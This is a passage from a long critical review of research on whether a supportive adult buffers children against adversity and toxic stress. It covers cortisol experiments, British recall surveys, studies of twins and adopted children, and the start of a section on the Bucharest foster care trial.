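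In a behavioural test from the same research, children watched faces on a screen and pressed a button for one expression, such as fear, while trying not to press for another. They pressed the button by mistake less often when they were with their mother than when they were with a stranger. This result made the brain scans more persuasive because it suggested that the mother's influence changed what children could do.

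Nolvi, Perasto and colleagues (2026), in *Does Parental Presence Influence Child Performance on an Emotional Go/No‐Go Task*, repeated the behavioural test with 501 Finnish children aged about nine and a half. Nim Tottenham, one of the team, also co-wrote the 2014 study. The researchers registered their predictions in advance. Each child did the task twice, once with a parent and a research assistant sitting alongside and once with only the assistant. From the earlier results, the team expected a parent to cut the rate of wrong presses by 20 percentage points, an effect large enough to detect with 10 children. The actual difference was about one percentage point and was not statistically significant. When the team put back the trials it had excluded for poor accuracy, the difference was still about one point and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

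These were mostly well-off, low-risk families, and the children did the task near the end of a three-hour visit. They were also close to the age at which the effect is supposed to fade, and the team did not scan their brains or report their cortisol. So the amygdala finding may still be right. But in the largest test of the claim, a parent's mere presence did not noticeably improve children's self-control at this age. It also made no difference how sensitive the mothers had been when the team observed them at 8 months, 2½ and 5 years.

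### From minutes to decades

The stress of the speech test is far milder than toxic stress. It most resembles that of the failed test and the flubbed lines that the Council lists as positive stress, and no ethics committee would let researchers expose children to anything much worse. Applying these findings to a violent home means assuming that an adult who can calm a child's brief stress response to a stranger's frown can also calm one that starts again every evening, sometimes because of the adult the child would turn to for comfort.

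A further assumption is that small effects add up. Parenteau and colleagues write only that repeated buffering "may accumulate" into lasting effects on a child's daily cortisol and brain development. To test this, researchers have to measure children's care early and their stress response years later. Hackman, Betancourt and colleagues (2013) did this with 55 healthy African American children from poor families in *Selective Impact of Early Parental Responsivity on Adolescent Stress Reactivity*. They rated how responsive the parents were when the children were 4, then measured the children's cortisol response to a speech test 11 to 14 years later. Those with more responsive parents had larger cortisol responses.

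That does not fit a simple account in which good care leads to low cortisol, and other findings do not fit it either. In *Determinants of Physiological and Perceived Physiological Stress Reactivity in Children and Adolescents*, children who felt less warmth from their parents had lower responses, as did adolescents whose parents were less involved. One possible reading is that a brisk response is healthy and that cold or harsh care can blunt it. The Council itself cites a 2011 study by Obradović and others that is compatible with this reading. In high-conflict homes, children with strong bodily reactions had more behaviour problems than their peers, and in peaceful homes they had far fewer. But if both high and low cortisol can be good signs, a smaller response in the laboratory does not show whether the adult has done the child any lasting good.

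The best evidence for a longer-term benefit comes from studies that measure wear on the body or the brain instead of cortisol responses. Brody and others found that poverty and discrimination were linked to signs of accumulated physical strain only in adolescents who had less support from their parents. *Early life stress and development*, a 2020 review, describes a similar result for brain connections involved in planning and emotion, which differed in adolescents living in poverty unless they reported strong parental support. These are buffering effects in the statistical sense, which Masten had found inconsistent in studies of behaviour, and the researchers observed hardship, support and outcome in the same young people. But the researchers did not assign the support, and healthier or calmer teenagers may be easier to support, as the sociable babies on Kauai were.

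Researchers have observed each part of the Council's chain, but in different people. The experiments link an adult's help to cortisol over an hour or two. Hackman's study links early care to cortisol in the teens, in the unexpected direction. The Kauai study links early care to success at 32, without hormone data connecting the two. None of these studies followed the same children from an adult's help, through a calmer stress response, to a better adult life, so the full sequence is an inference.

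Even if every link is real, the whole chain may be weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one SD more support lowers a child's everyday exposure to cortisol by 0.3 SD, that one SD less exposure improves self-control by 0.3 SD, and that one SD more self-control improves the adult outcome by 0.3 SD. Each effect would be respectable on its own, but their combined effect would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 SD, or less than half a point on an IQ scale. A devoted adult could still do far more good than that by teaching the child, finding them opportunities, or getting them out of danger, but then cortisol would have little to do with why the child did well.

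## British surveys of adults who recalled someone they could trust

In 2015, interviewers visited homes across Wales, Hertfordshire, Luton and Northamptonshire and asked adults whether they had a supportive adult in childhood and how they live now. *Does continuous trusted adult support in childhood impart life-course resilience* (Bellis, Hardcastle and colleagues, 2017) analysed the answers of 7,047 people aged 18 to 69.

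The interviewers asked about nine kinds of adversity before the age of 18: physical, verbal and sexual abuse, parents' separation, domestic violence, and living with someone who was mentally ill, drank heavily, used drugs or had been to prison. They asked only one question about support, which was whether there had been an adult "who you could trust and talk to about any personal problems". Bellis and colleagues counted people as supported only if they said such an adult had always been available. They put everyone else in the other group, including people who had such an adult some of the time. The survey therefore compares constant support with anything less, whereas the slogan is about having one adult or none.

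In the sample, 46.4 per cent of people recalled constant support from a trusted adult in childhood. The figure was 50.9 per cent among those with no adversity and 23.4 per cent among those with four or more kinds.

Of the 726 people with four or more kinds of adversity, about 170 recalled constant support, and 469 did not have low well-being as adults. Even if all 170 were among the 469, almost two thirds of those who avoided low well-being did so without constant support. Werner, by contrast, reported that every resilient child on Kauai had someone. But many of the British adults without constant support probably had an adult they could turn to some of the time. The standard for doing well was also much lower than Werner's. Low well-being meant scoring more than one standard deviation below average on seven questions about the past two weeks, such as how often the person had felt relaxed,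 useful or close to others, and only 15.5 per cent of the sample scored that low.

People who recalled constant support were still doing better. Among those with four or more kinds of adversity in the poorest fifth of areas, 23.9 per cent of people with constant support had low well-being, against 44.4 per cent of the rest, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and region. Bellis and colleagues also looked at smoking daily, eating at most one portion of fruit or vegetables a day, and having six or more drinks in one session at least once a week. In the same poor areas, 7.1 per cent of people with constant support had two or more of these habits, against 21.5 per cent of the rest. Rates of daily smoking hardly differed, at 41.8 and 47.9 per cent. Bellis and colleagues suggest that nicotine addiction, friends who smoke and decades of advertising may have been too strong for a trusted adult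 to counteract.

### Does the benefit grow with adversity?

Bellis and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who do not. In the poorest areas, the odds of low well-being were 44.4 ÷ 55.6 = 0.80 for people without constant support and 23.9 ÷ 76.1 = 0.31 for people with it. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's, here about 2.5.

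Compared with people who had constant support and no adversity, people with four or more kinds of adversity had an odds ratio for low well-being of 3.27 if they had constant support and 8.32 if they did not. Bellis and colleagues describe the second group as 8.32 times "more likely" to have low well-being, which overstates the difference. Working back from their figures, about 9 per cent of the comparison group in the poorest areas had low well-being, compared with 44 per cent of the second group, which is about five times as many.

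Among people without any adversity, the odds ratio was 1 by definition for those who had constant support and 2.44 for those who lacked it. The gap between 3.27 and 8.32 is about the same proportionally, so it does not by itself show buffering. The table divides the odds ratio without support by the odds ratio with it at each level of adversity. A figure of 1 would mean that support made no difference.

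| Kinds of adversity | Low well-being | Two or more harmful habits | Daily smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| One | 2.23 | 1.08 | 1.25 |
| Two or three | 2.06 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Four or more | 2.54 | 3.58 | 1.28 |

For low well-being the ratio barely changes, which is a promotive pattern, but the benefit in percentage points doubles. In the poorest areas, the gap is about 10 points among people with no adversity (9 per cent against 19) and about 20 points among those with four or more kinds. Low well-being is more common after a hard childhood, so the same proportional reduction in the odds prevents more cases. The difference in points is the more useful measure for deciding where to spend money. But if a trusted adult did something special for children in trouble, the ratio should rise as well, and it stays about the same.

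For harmful habits, the benefit does grow with adversity, however it is measured. In the poorest areas, the gap is less than one point among people with no adversity and 14 points among those with four or more kinds. The published margins of error suggest this increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is much less certain, because only about 170 people had both constant support and four or more kinds of adversity, and perhaps a dozen of them had two or more of the habits. The change comes from diet and drinking, since the ratio for smoking stays flat.

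### Which adults, and how many

*Adult support during childhood* (Ashton, Davies and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2017 survey that put the same question about a trusted adult to 2,497 people in Wales. Of these, 77.5 per cent said they had always had one, compared with 43.7 per cent in the Welsh part of the 2015 survey. The childhoods of people aged 18 to 69 cannot have improved that much in two years, so the difference must come from who took part or how the two teams asked the question and sorted the answers. Ashton and colleagues do not discuss the difference, but it is a reason to distrust any precise estimate of how many children lack a trusted adult.

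Respondents to the 2017 survey also chose which adults had always been important sources of support, from a list of ten that included parents, other relatives, teachers, sports coaches and social workers. Ashton and colleagues compared the answers with seven things that may help a child cope, such as having a role model, supportive friends or a sense of belonging at school. Respondents were recalling these seven things from childhood too, so the results do not show how they fared as adults.

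People with more supportive adults also reported more of these resources. Friends who stood by them were recalled by 60 per cent of people who named no supportive adult, 71 per cent of those who named one, 89 per cent of those who named two and 97 per cent of those who named four or more. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and local deprivation, people with one supporter were not significantly more likely to recall such friends than people with none, but people with two were. This fits the network of relatives and neighbours on Kauai better than it fits the idea of "at least one" supportive adult.

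Who the adults were also mattered. The odds ratios below compare each group with people who named nobody on the list.

| Sources of support | Had a role model | Had supportive friends |
|---|---|---|
| Other adults but no parent | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One parent only | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Both parents only | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| One parent and other adults | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| Both parents and other adults | 16.6 | 8.8 |

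On at least six of the seven resources, people who had other supportive adults but no supportive parent did no better than people who had no supportive adult at all. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a teacher or mentor can replace a parent. Yet other adults seemed to add a good deal when one parent was supportive too. One explanation is that children learn to trust and confide at home and then get more from a coach or an aunt. Another is that children without a supportive parent had worse childhoods in other ways, which this comparison did not adjust for. Ashton and colleagues also acknowledge that the data do not show whether a supportive adult was the one who had hurt the child.

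### How far to trust the memories

Both surveys asked people about their childhood and their adult outcomes in the same interview. If mood affects what people remember, it can create a link between support and well-being where none exists. Suppose that 100 contented people and 100 unhappy people had identical childhoods, but 60 of the contented and only 40 of the unhappy remember an adult who was always there. The odds of being unhappy are then 60 to 40 among people who recall no such adult and 40 to 60 among people who do. This gives an odds ratio of 2.25, close to the real figures for low well-being, even though the adults in this example made no difference.

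Nivison, Vandell and colleagues (2021), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validity of Retrospective Assessments*, measured how closely such memories match what happened in childhood. About 800 Americans who had been followed since infancy rated, at 26, how emotionally available each parent had been. Researchers had filmed the parents with their children over the years, but those observations explained only 4 per cent of the differences in ratings of mothers and 1 per cent for fathers. All the childhood evidence together explained about a quarter of the differences, while depressive symptoms at 26 and current closeness to the family explained about 40 per cent.

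Some of that 40 per cent may reflect accurate memory, since good parents tend to have grown-up children who still feel close to them. The ratings also matched what the same people had said about their parents when they were about 11 to 18 much better than they matched the films. People may remember how supported they felt more accurately than what their parents did. The feeling may also matter more for a claim about having someone to rely on.

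According to *Measuring early experiences*, a 2025 review, recalled experiences are more strongly linked to subjective outcomes than to objective ones. The British results partly fit this pattern. Among people with no adversity, support was clearly linked to well-being and only weakly to smoking or to having several harmful habits. But mood less easily explains the large gap in habits among people with four or more kinds of adversity, so that gap is better evidence of a real benefit than the gap in well-being. It is still far from proof, because unhappy people may also eat badly and drink more.

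Memories of harm are unreliable too. *Agreement Between Prospective and Retrospective Measures of Childhood Maltreatment* (Baldwin, Reuben and colleagues, 2019) pooled 16 studies that had both evidence from childhood and later recall. On average, 52 per cent of people with evidence of maltreatment did not report it later, and 56 per cent of those who reported it had no matching evidence from childhood. Agreement was 0.19 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The unmatched memories may still be accurate, because officials and parents miss or hide a great deal of abuse. Better questions also improve agreement. *Agreement between retrospective and prospective assessments of childhood abuse revisited* (Nivison, Filetti and colleagues, 2024) found a kappa of 0.56 using long, detailed interviews about childhood relationships, whereas the British surveys used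 short standard questions.

Such errors can also hide a benefit. Coleman, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Psycho-social factors associated with disagreement between prospective and retrospective measures*, studied 152 British twins whom researchers had identified as severely maltreated by the age of 12. Of these, 110 did not report the maltreatment at 18. Compared with the 42 who did, they had described more involvement from supportive adults at 12, and they were less lonely and less often depressed at 18. If the same thing happened in the survey by Bellis and colleagues, some people whom a trusted adult had helped to recover would have reported less adversity than they had suffered. The supported people left in the "four or more" group would then be those who had recovered least, and support would look less useful than it was.

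### Newer surveys of positive experiences

Researchers have since widened the question from one trusted adult to a list of good experiences. A common scale has seven items, two of which are about adults. One is having an adult at home who made the child feel safe and protected, and the other is having at least two adults, apart from parents, who took a genuine interest in the child. The rest cover talking to family about feelings, family support in hard times, friends, belonging at school and community traditions.

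Sege, Aslam and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to these items from 20,916 adults in Kansas, Montana, South Carolina and Wisconsin in *Positive Childhood Experiences and Adult Health and Opportunity Outcomes*. Of those who recalled six or seven of the experiences, 14.2 per cent had had depression, compared with 45.3 per cent of those who recalled none. Unlike in Britain, smoking differed considerably between the two groups, at 36 and 58 per cent respectively. Sege and colleagues valued the lower rates of illness and early death at $215.9 billion a year, but noted that this kind of data cannot establish what caused them.

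That caution matters because they matched people on age, sex, race and state, but not on adversity. Only 2.5 per cent of adults recalled none of the seven experiences, and a childhood with no safe adult, no friends and no family support was probably a violent or neglectful one. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of good experiences with the harm of bad ones. It also offers little evidence that a single good experience protects people. Among those who recalled one or two of the experiences, 41.4 per cent had had depression, not significantly different from the rate among those who recalled none.

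Results from surveys that use the same seven items are still hard to compare because the surveys score answers differently. Sege and colleagues counted an experience if it had happened often or most of the time. *Positive childhood experiences reduce suicide risk in Japanese youth*, a 2025 study, used yes-or-no answers, and *Adverse Childhood Experiences and Mental Health Among Adolescents, Young Adults, and Adults*, a Turkish survey from 2026, added up ratings from 1 to 5.

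*The impact of positive experiences in childhood and adolescence* (Telford, Healy and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of adult recall by reviewing only studies that recorded the experiences before age 18. It found 20 such studies, with 63,271 participants. Engaged parenting, support from friends and a sense of belonging at school were among the experiences linked to less depression in adulthood, but the studies differed too much to calculate an average effect.

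*Factors mitigating the harmful effects of intimate partner violence*, a study of a British birth cohort, tested for buffering with records of this kind. For each child, the researchers counted the areas of life, out of 11, in which the child was in the top quarter between the ages of about 9 and 14. Each additional area was associated with a depressive symptom score about 4 per cent lower at 18. This difference was almost the same whether or not the child's parents had been violent towards each other, so the pattern was promotive rather than buffering. Warm parenting at 12, taken by itself, had only a weak link with later symptoms, and the margin of error included no link.

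## British twins followed from age 5 to 18

Researchers on the Environmental Risk Longitudinal Twin Study (E-Risk) asked children at 12 about supportive adults and assessed their mental health at 18. This avoids a problem with the British surveys, which relied on adults' memories, which mood can distort. The study follows 2,232 same-sex twins born in England and Wales in 1994 and 1995, whose families represent the country's full range of incomes and neighbourhoods. Researchers visited them at 5, 7, 10, 12 and 18, and 93 per cent took part in the last visit. Because the children are twins, the study can also help to separate the effect of a supportive adult from the effect of genes, which was impossible in the Kauai study.

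*Testing whether multi-level factors protect poly-victimised children against psychopathology in early adulthood* (Blangis, Arseneault and colleagues, 2024) compared nine possible protective factors in the 2,066 twins who took part at 18. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and an independent analyst rewrote the code and checked the results.

### Nine possible protective factors

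The team counted six kinds of victimisation before age 12: physical abuse, sexual abuse, emotional abuse or neglect, physical neglect, bullying, and violence between the mother and her partner. They drew on interviews with mothers and children, home visitors' notes and information from clinicians. The 720 children who had experienced two or more kinds counted as "poly-victimised". Mild cases were included, and a single violent incident between the parents was enough for a mild rating. The group therefore ranges from children who suffered years of abuse to children who were bullied and whose parents had one physical fight.

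The outcome was a single score for psychiatric symptoms in the year before the interview at 18. People with one mental disorder often have another, so the score combines 11 sets of symptoms, including depression, post-traumatic stress, cannabis dependence and psychosis. It has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and higher scores mean worse symptoms. Poly-victimised children averaged 104.4 and the others 97.6. Adjusting for sex, social class and mental illness in the family reduced the gap to 4.8 points, about a third of a standard deviation.

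The table shows how strongly each factor was associated with this score among the poly-victimised children, after the same adjustment. A figure of −0.15 means children one SD higher on the factor had symptom scores 0.15 SD lower on average.

| Factor | Source of the information | Age | Link with symptoms at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supportive adult | The child's answers | 12 | −0.15 |
| A happy, orderly home | Home visitors | 7 and 10 | −0.08 |
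| Neighbours who trust and help each other | Neighbours | 13–14 | −0.06 |
| A mother who keeps track of the child | The mother | 10 and 12 | −0.05 |
| IQ | Tests | 5 | −0.02 |
| Warmth between the twins | The mother | 7 and 10 | −0.02 |
| Planning, attention and memory | Tests | 5 | −0.01 |
| The mother's warmth | Recordings of the mother | 5 and 10 | 0.02 |
| A friendly, confident temperament | Home visitors | 5 | 0.05 |

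Having a supportive adult was the only one of the nine factors tested with a statistically significant link to later mental health, and the link remained significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. This is better evidence than anything from Kauai that support in childhood predicts later mental health, because the researchers recorded the support six years before the outcome and included the children who did badly.

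It is weaker evidence that a supportive adult matters more than the other factors. The margin of error runs from about −0.24 to −0.06 for the adult and from about −0.16 to just above zero for a happy home, so the two could easily be equal. The comparison also favours the adult because researchers measured adult support six years before the outcome, but IQ and temperament 13 years before. Adult support is also the only one of the nine factors based on the child's own opinion, and the outcome is based on an interview with the same person at 18. A gloomy 12-year-old may overlook the adults who care about her and, at 18, report more symptoms.

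It is puzzling that the mother's warmth had no link with later symptoms in this group. Blangis and colleagues could not tell who the supportive adults were, but many must have been mothers. Either the important adult was often somebody else, or a child's sense of being supported differs from the warmth a listener hears in a mother's voice.

### What a point of support is worth

The children answered 13 questions, such as whether there was an adult they could go to if they were in trouble. *Protective Factors for Psychotic Symptoms Among Poly-victimized Children*, an earlier study of the same twins, scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 26 points. Each extra point was associated with a symptom score 0.61 points lower.

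Most children scored close to the maximum. The median score among poly-victimised children was 25, and three quarters of them scored 22 or more. A child could score 22 by answering "sometimes true" to four questions and "true" to the other nine. So the study mostly compares children who felt sure of an adult's support with children who felt slightly less sure. It provides little evidence about the difference between having one supportive adult and having none.

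Raising a child's support score from 22 to 26 corresponds to 4 × 0.61 = 2.4 fewer symptom points, about half of the 4.8-point gap linked to victimisation. Closing the whole gap would take about 8 points of support, but at least half of the poly-victimised children could gain no more than one point. A child who answered "sometimes true" to every item would score 13 and would be predicted to have almost 8 more symptom points than a child with the maximum score. However, few children scored so low, and this estimate assumes that each point of support corresponds to the same difference in symptoms across the scale.

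A shortage of supportive adults cannot be the main reason children with hard lives have more symptoms. Stock, Lacey and colleagues (2024), in *Can a warm and supportive adult protect against mental health problems*, divided the same twins by whether they had experienced any of nine kinds of adversity in the family, such as abuse, parental separation or a parent's mental illness. Children with at least one kind averaged 23.5 for support, and the rest averaged 24.3. At 0.61 symptom points for each point of support, that difference would explain less than half a point of the 5-point gap in symptoms between the two groups.

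### A benefit for everyone

In the whole sample, each additional point of support was associated with a symptom score 0.52 points lower, close to the 0.61 among poly-victimised children. The interaction was not significant, so the pattern looks promotive, but this is far from certain. The reduction associated with each point of support was an estimated 0.09 points larger for poly-victimised children than for other children, with a margin of error from 0.56 points larger to 0.38 points smaller. The association might be about twice as strong for poly-victimised children, or only about a quarter as strong.

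The earlier study of psychotic symptoms at 12 also found no significant interactions, and Stock and colleagues found no consistent ones. A third possibility is that support helps least when adversity is greatest. *Childhood Family Support as a Protective Factor for Adult Mental Health* reports that the link between family support in childhood and lower distress in adulthood weakened as adversity increased.

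Blangis and colleagues repeated their analysis using only children who had suffered two or more severe kinds of victimisation. The link with support was about as large, but it was no longer significant. This may be because the group was small, but it leaves the claim without firm evidence among the children it is most often about. *Violent experiences and neighbourhoods during adolescence*, another study of the same cohort, looked at teenagers who had personally experienced severe violence. Those with family support at 18 were less likely to have a psychiatric disorder. Among teenagers who also lived in very disorderly neighbourhoods, the link was not significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers measured support and psychiatric disorders at the same age, so a disorder could have strained the family rather than resulted from a lack of support.

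If the benefit is promotive, meaning that it doesn't depend on whether a child has been victimised, there is no special reason to target victimised children when providing supportive adults. Blangis and colleagues suggest offering this help to all children, but starting with poly-victimised children where money is short, because they have more symptoms to begin with.

### "Most consistent" and "strongest"

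One cohort isn't enough to show how a supportive adult ranks among protective factors. *Resilience in Children Exposed to Violence* (Yule, Houston and Grych, 2019) pooled 118 studies. In those that followed children over time, the simple correlation between family support and doing well was 0.18. The additive effect, which adjusts for how much violence the children had experienced, was 0.10, and the buffering effect was 0.07.

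These correlations are small. Suppose half of a group of children have high support, the other half have low support, and half of the whole group do well. With a correlation of 0.18, 59 per cent of the well-supported children and 41 per cent of the others would do well. With a correlation of 0.10, it would be 55 and 45 per cent. The link in E-Risk, at 0.15, is in line with the earlier research. Yule and colleagues also found effects over time for self-regulation and for support at school, so family support is one of several factors with good evidence behind them.

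Reviews that count findings instead of pooling them produce similar lists. Gartland, Riggs and colleagues (2019), in *What factors are associated with resilient outcomes in children*, reviewed 30 studies of children aged about 5 to 12 who had faced poverty, maltreatment, war or the loss of a parent. The evidence was best for thinking skills, control of emotions, relationships with caregivers and engagement with school. *Editorial perspective*, a commentary on a review of longitudinal studies by Buchanan and others, names social support and education as the factors that came up most often in research on adults who had several kinds of adversity in childhood. Social support there can come from friends as well as from a caring adult.

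Relationships with adults do turn up consistently, but so do thinking skills, self-control and school. Masten and Coatsworth had already found this for intelligence in 1998. Counting how often a factor turns up favours whatever researchers study most, which in Gartland's review was the child's own traits. *Factors associated with mental health resilience*, a review of research on the children of depressed parents, lists 70 protective factors and reports that school and childcare were among the areas researchers had examined least. A teacher's support could therefore matter a great deal to these children and still rank low in such a count.

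Counts also leave out the size of each effect. Gartland and colleagues could not compare effect sizes because almost every study defined resilience differently. Some required that a child have no psychiatric diagnosis, and others required good marks or good behaviour in class. None of this research shows that a supportive adult is the strongest protective factor.

### Comparing identical twins

All these correlations have the weakness Werner saw on Kauai. The genes that help a child do well may also bring that child more support.

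Comparing identical twins is a way round this problem. They have the same genes and usually grow up in the same home, so neither can explain a difference between them. In a hypothetical example with two pairs, the twins in the first family score 26 and 24 for support, and both have a symptom score of 95. The twins in the second family score 20 and 18 for support, and both have a symptom score of 105. Across all four children, more support goes with fewer symptoms. But the better-supported twin in each pair is no healthier than the other, so whatever makes the second family worse off must be something the twins share.

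Bowes, Maughan and colleagues (2010), in *Families promote emotional and behavioural resilience to bullying*, used this method on identical twins in E-Risk who had both been bullied at primary school. Each mother spoke for five minutes about each twin, when the twins were 5 and again when they were 10, and trained listeners rated how warm she sounded. Some mothers evidently felt differently about their two children, even though the twins had the same genes. The twin their mother spoke about more warmly tended to have fewer behaviour problems at 10 and 12 (the correlation between the two differences was −0.23).

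Bowes and colleagues concluded that warmth protects bullied children through the environment. Their comparison rules out genes, but it doesn't show whether the warmth or the behaviour came first. A twin who behaves badly for some other reason, such as a bad set of friends, may get a cooler description from his mother. She also supplied half of the information on behaviour, so a mother who is cross with one twin may both sound colder and report more problems. Warmth was linked only to behaviour, and the bullied twin who received more of it did no better on emotional problems, such as worry and low mood.

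Stock and colleagues used the method to study the supportive adult. They looked at twins who had experienced at least one kind of adversity in the family, and used the same 13 questions as Blangis and colleagues. The table gives the size of each link in SDs, first for ordinary comparisons between children, then within all twin pairs, and finally within identical pairs.

| | Between children | Within all twin pairs | Within identical pairs |
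|---|---|---|---|
| **Adult support** | | | |
| Emotional problems at 12 | −0.21 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Behaviour problems at 12 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Psychiatric symptoms at 18 | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| **Mother's warmth** | | | |
| Emotional problems at 12 | −0.16 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Behaviour problems at 12 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Psychiatric symptoms at 18 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

In the ordinary comparison, the association between adult support and symptoms at 18 is −0.14, close to the −0.15 that Blangis and colleagues found. Within identical pairs it shrinks to −0.02, or about a third of a point on the symptom scale for one SD more support, and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Across the three outcomes, the associations with adult support shrink by 81 per cent on average. Most of the apparent benefit of a supportive adult in this cohort therefore seems to come from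 genes or from aspects of the home that twins share.

Several researchers worked on both 2024 papers, but the papers' advice is hard to reconcile. Blangis and colleagues recommend programmes that make supportive adults more available, once researchers have evaluated them. Stock and colleagues write that research which ignored genes and the wider home has encouraged "over-optimistic expectations" of such programmes. The comparison within twin pairs deserves more weight for the causal claim, because it removes explanations that the other analysis could only partly adjust for.

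It has its own weakness, which is that errors of measurement do more damage to differences than to scores. If two twins have similar levels of support, much of the gap between their answers may be noise, and noise hides real effects. The size of this problem can be estimated. If R is the reliability of a measure (the share of its variation that is real) and r is the correlation between twins, the reliability of the difference between them is

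(R − r) ÷ (1 − r)

The 13 questions had a reliability of 0.85, based on how well the answers agreed with one another, and identical twins' scores correlated at 0.37. The reliability of the difference between twins' scores is therefore (0.85 − 0.37) ÷ (1 − 0.37) = 0.76. Measurement error would make a real effect look about 10 per cent smaller within pairs than between children, far less than the 81 per cent observed. The true reliability is probably below 0.85, because that figure doesn't account for children answering differently a week later. But it would have to be about 0.42 for measurement error to explain all of the shrinkage.

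A harder problem is that twins in the same home often have the same adults. When one twin reports more support than the other, their grandmother may be equally devoted to both, and the twins may see her differently. The comparison would then test the effect of a child's outlook more than that of a grandmother. A real benefit is also within the margin of error, which for symptoms at 18 extends to −0.08, more than half the size of the original link.

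The link between the mother's warmth and symptoms at 18 was more robust. It shrank from −0.10 to −0.06 within identical pairs but stayed significant, even after adjustment for differences in the twins' behaviour and mood at 5. It also avoids the shared-informant problem in Bowes's study, because the measure of warmth came from the mother's recording and the twins reported their own symptoms. But one SD more warmth corresponded to a difference of less than one point on the symptom scale.

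Harshness may matter more than warmth. Wickersham, Caspi and colleagues (2025), in *Maternal expressions of warmth and negativity and adolescent mental health*, studied 529 pairs of identical twins from the same cohort, with and without adversity. They used the recordings from age 10, which listeners had also rated for criticism and hostility, from 0 for none to 5 for a mother who actively disliked the child. Each extra point of negativity towards one twin went with a symptom score at 18 that was 1.8 points higher than the other twin's. The link remained after adjustment for differences at 5 and for birth weight. Each extra point of warmth went with a score 1.6 points lower, but this result was not quite significant. Wickersham and colleagues acknowledge that a child's problems may make a mother more critical, and their adjustment does not account for problems that began between 5 and 10.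 If the effect is real, a good adult may help a child partly by not disparaging them.

### The case against upbringing

Behaviour geneticists, who study twins and adopted children to find out why people differ, object more broadly to the claim about caring adults. They have repeatedly found that growing up in the same home does little to make siblings alike as adults, once their shared genes are accounted for. If a whole upbringing has so little effect, one adult in it can hardly transform a child's life.

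Their usual calculation starts from the fact that identical twins share all their genes and non-identical twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds share a home. If genes account for a fraction A of the differences between people and shared upbringing for a fraction C, identical twins should correlate at A + C and non-identical twins at ½A + C. A is therefore twice the gap between the two correlations, and C is the identical twins' correlation minus A. The remaining variation, which makes even identical twins differ, comes from experiences that only one of them had and from measurement error.

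Stock and colleagues report the correlations for the twins who had faced adversity in the family, and the shares follow from them.

| | Identical twins' correlation | Non-identical twins' correlation | Genes | Shared upbringing | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric symptoms at 18 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| Behaviour problems at 12 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Adult support, as the child reported it | 0.37 | 0.22 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
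| Mother's warmth | 0.70 | 0.61 | 18% | 52% | 30% |

With fewer than 400 pairs of each kind, any of these shares could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, but they still fit the objection. Shared upbringing accounts for perhaps a quarter of the differences in behaviour at 12 and very little of the differences in symptoms at 18. Genes also seem to account for nearly a third of the differences in how much support children said they had, as one would expect if children partly attract their supporters or if temperament affects how they see those supporters.

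The objection is a good one against the claim that a warm home determines a child's future, but weaker against the claim that a supportive adult helps, partly because a cause that explains a small share of the variation can still have a fair-sized effect. The share that a single cause explains is the square of its correlation with the outcome. If one feature of the home produced the whole 7 per cent, its correlation with symptoms would be about 0.26 (the square root of 0.07), which is higher than the correlation Yule and colleagues found for family support.

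The calculation also counts as "shared" only what makes siblings alike. A teacher who befriends one twin, or a father who prefers the other, belongs under "everything else", which is the largest share for symptoms at 18, at 49 per cent. That share also includes friends, illnesses, luck and mistakes in the data, so nobody knows how much of it is related to adults. Wickersham's results suggest that some of it is, and so does *A person‐centered and genetically informed approach toward characterizing multidomain resilience*, a twin study of young people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Within identical pairs, the twin who was doing better reported more parental involvement (a correlation of 0.25), and the parents reported less conflict with that twin. The popularity and drug use of the twins' friends showed no such link. The direction is again uncertain, because a twin who is doing well is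 easier to get along with.

Adopted children provide a separate check because they share no genes with the parents who raise them. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes*, a review of research designed to separate genes from upbringing, describes a study by Elam and others of 316 adoptive families with children aged between 2 and 4½. Children with more hostile adoptive parents were more disruptive with their peers, which genes passed from parent to child cannot explain. But toddlers whose birth mothers scored low on a measure of motivation were less interested in other people, and their adoptive parents were more hostile towards them. The children's inherited traits affected how their adoptive parents treated them, and that treatment predicted how the children behaved. Werner suspected the same two-way process on Kauai, and here the researchers could observe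 both directions.

The most important reply is that twin studies cover a limited range of homes. The share of variation that a cause explains depends on how much the cause varies. If every child in a study had enough to eat, food would explain none of the differences in height, even though starvation would still stunt a child's growth. Almost all the E-Risk children lived with a parent, and even among the poly-victimised children, half scored 25 or 26 out of 26 for adult support. Among children like these, a little more support seems to make little difference to mental health at 18, but the study cannot show what happens to a child who has no adult, because nearly every child in it had one.

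## The Bucharest trial of foster care

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project started with 136 young children in Romanian institutions, where they came close to having no supportive adult. The researchers drew lots to decide which children would go to a foster family. The project is still the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution.

### The institutions and the lottery

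Nicolae Ceaușescu, who led Romania from 1965 to 1989, forced up the birth rate in a country with widespread poverty, and many parents abandoned children to state orphanages. *The Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (Wade, Parsons and colleagues, 2022), a review by members of the trial's team, puts the number of children in institutions by 1989 at more than 170,000. The institutions were generally overcrowded and understaffed. In such places, according to *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026), rotating staff each look after many children and provide food, shelter and basic medical care, but often little warmth or individual attention.

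Before the random assignment, the team compared the children in institutions with children of the same age who lived with their families. Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues (2005), in *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania*, found serious attachment disturbances among the institutionalized children by every method they used. Even within the institutions, the quality of care a child received was related to how well the child had formed an attachment.

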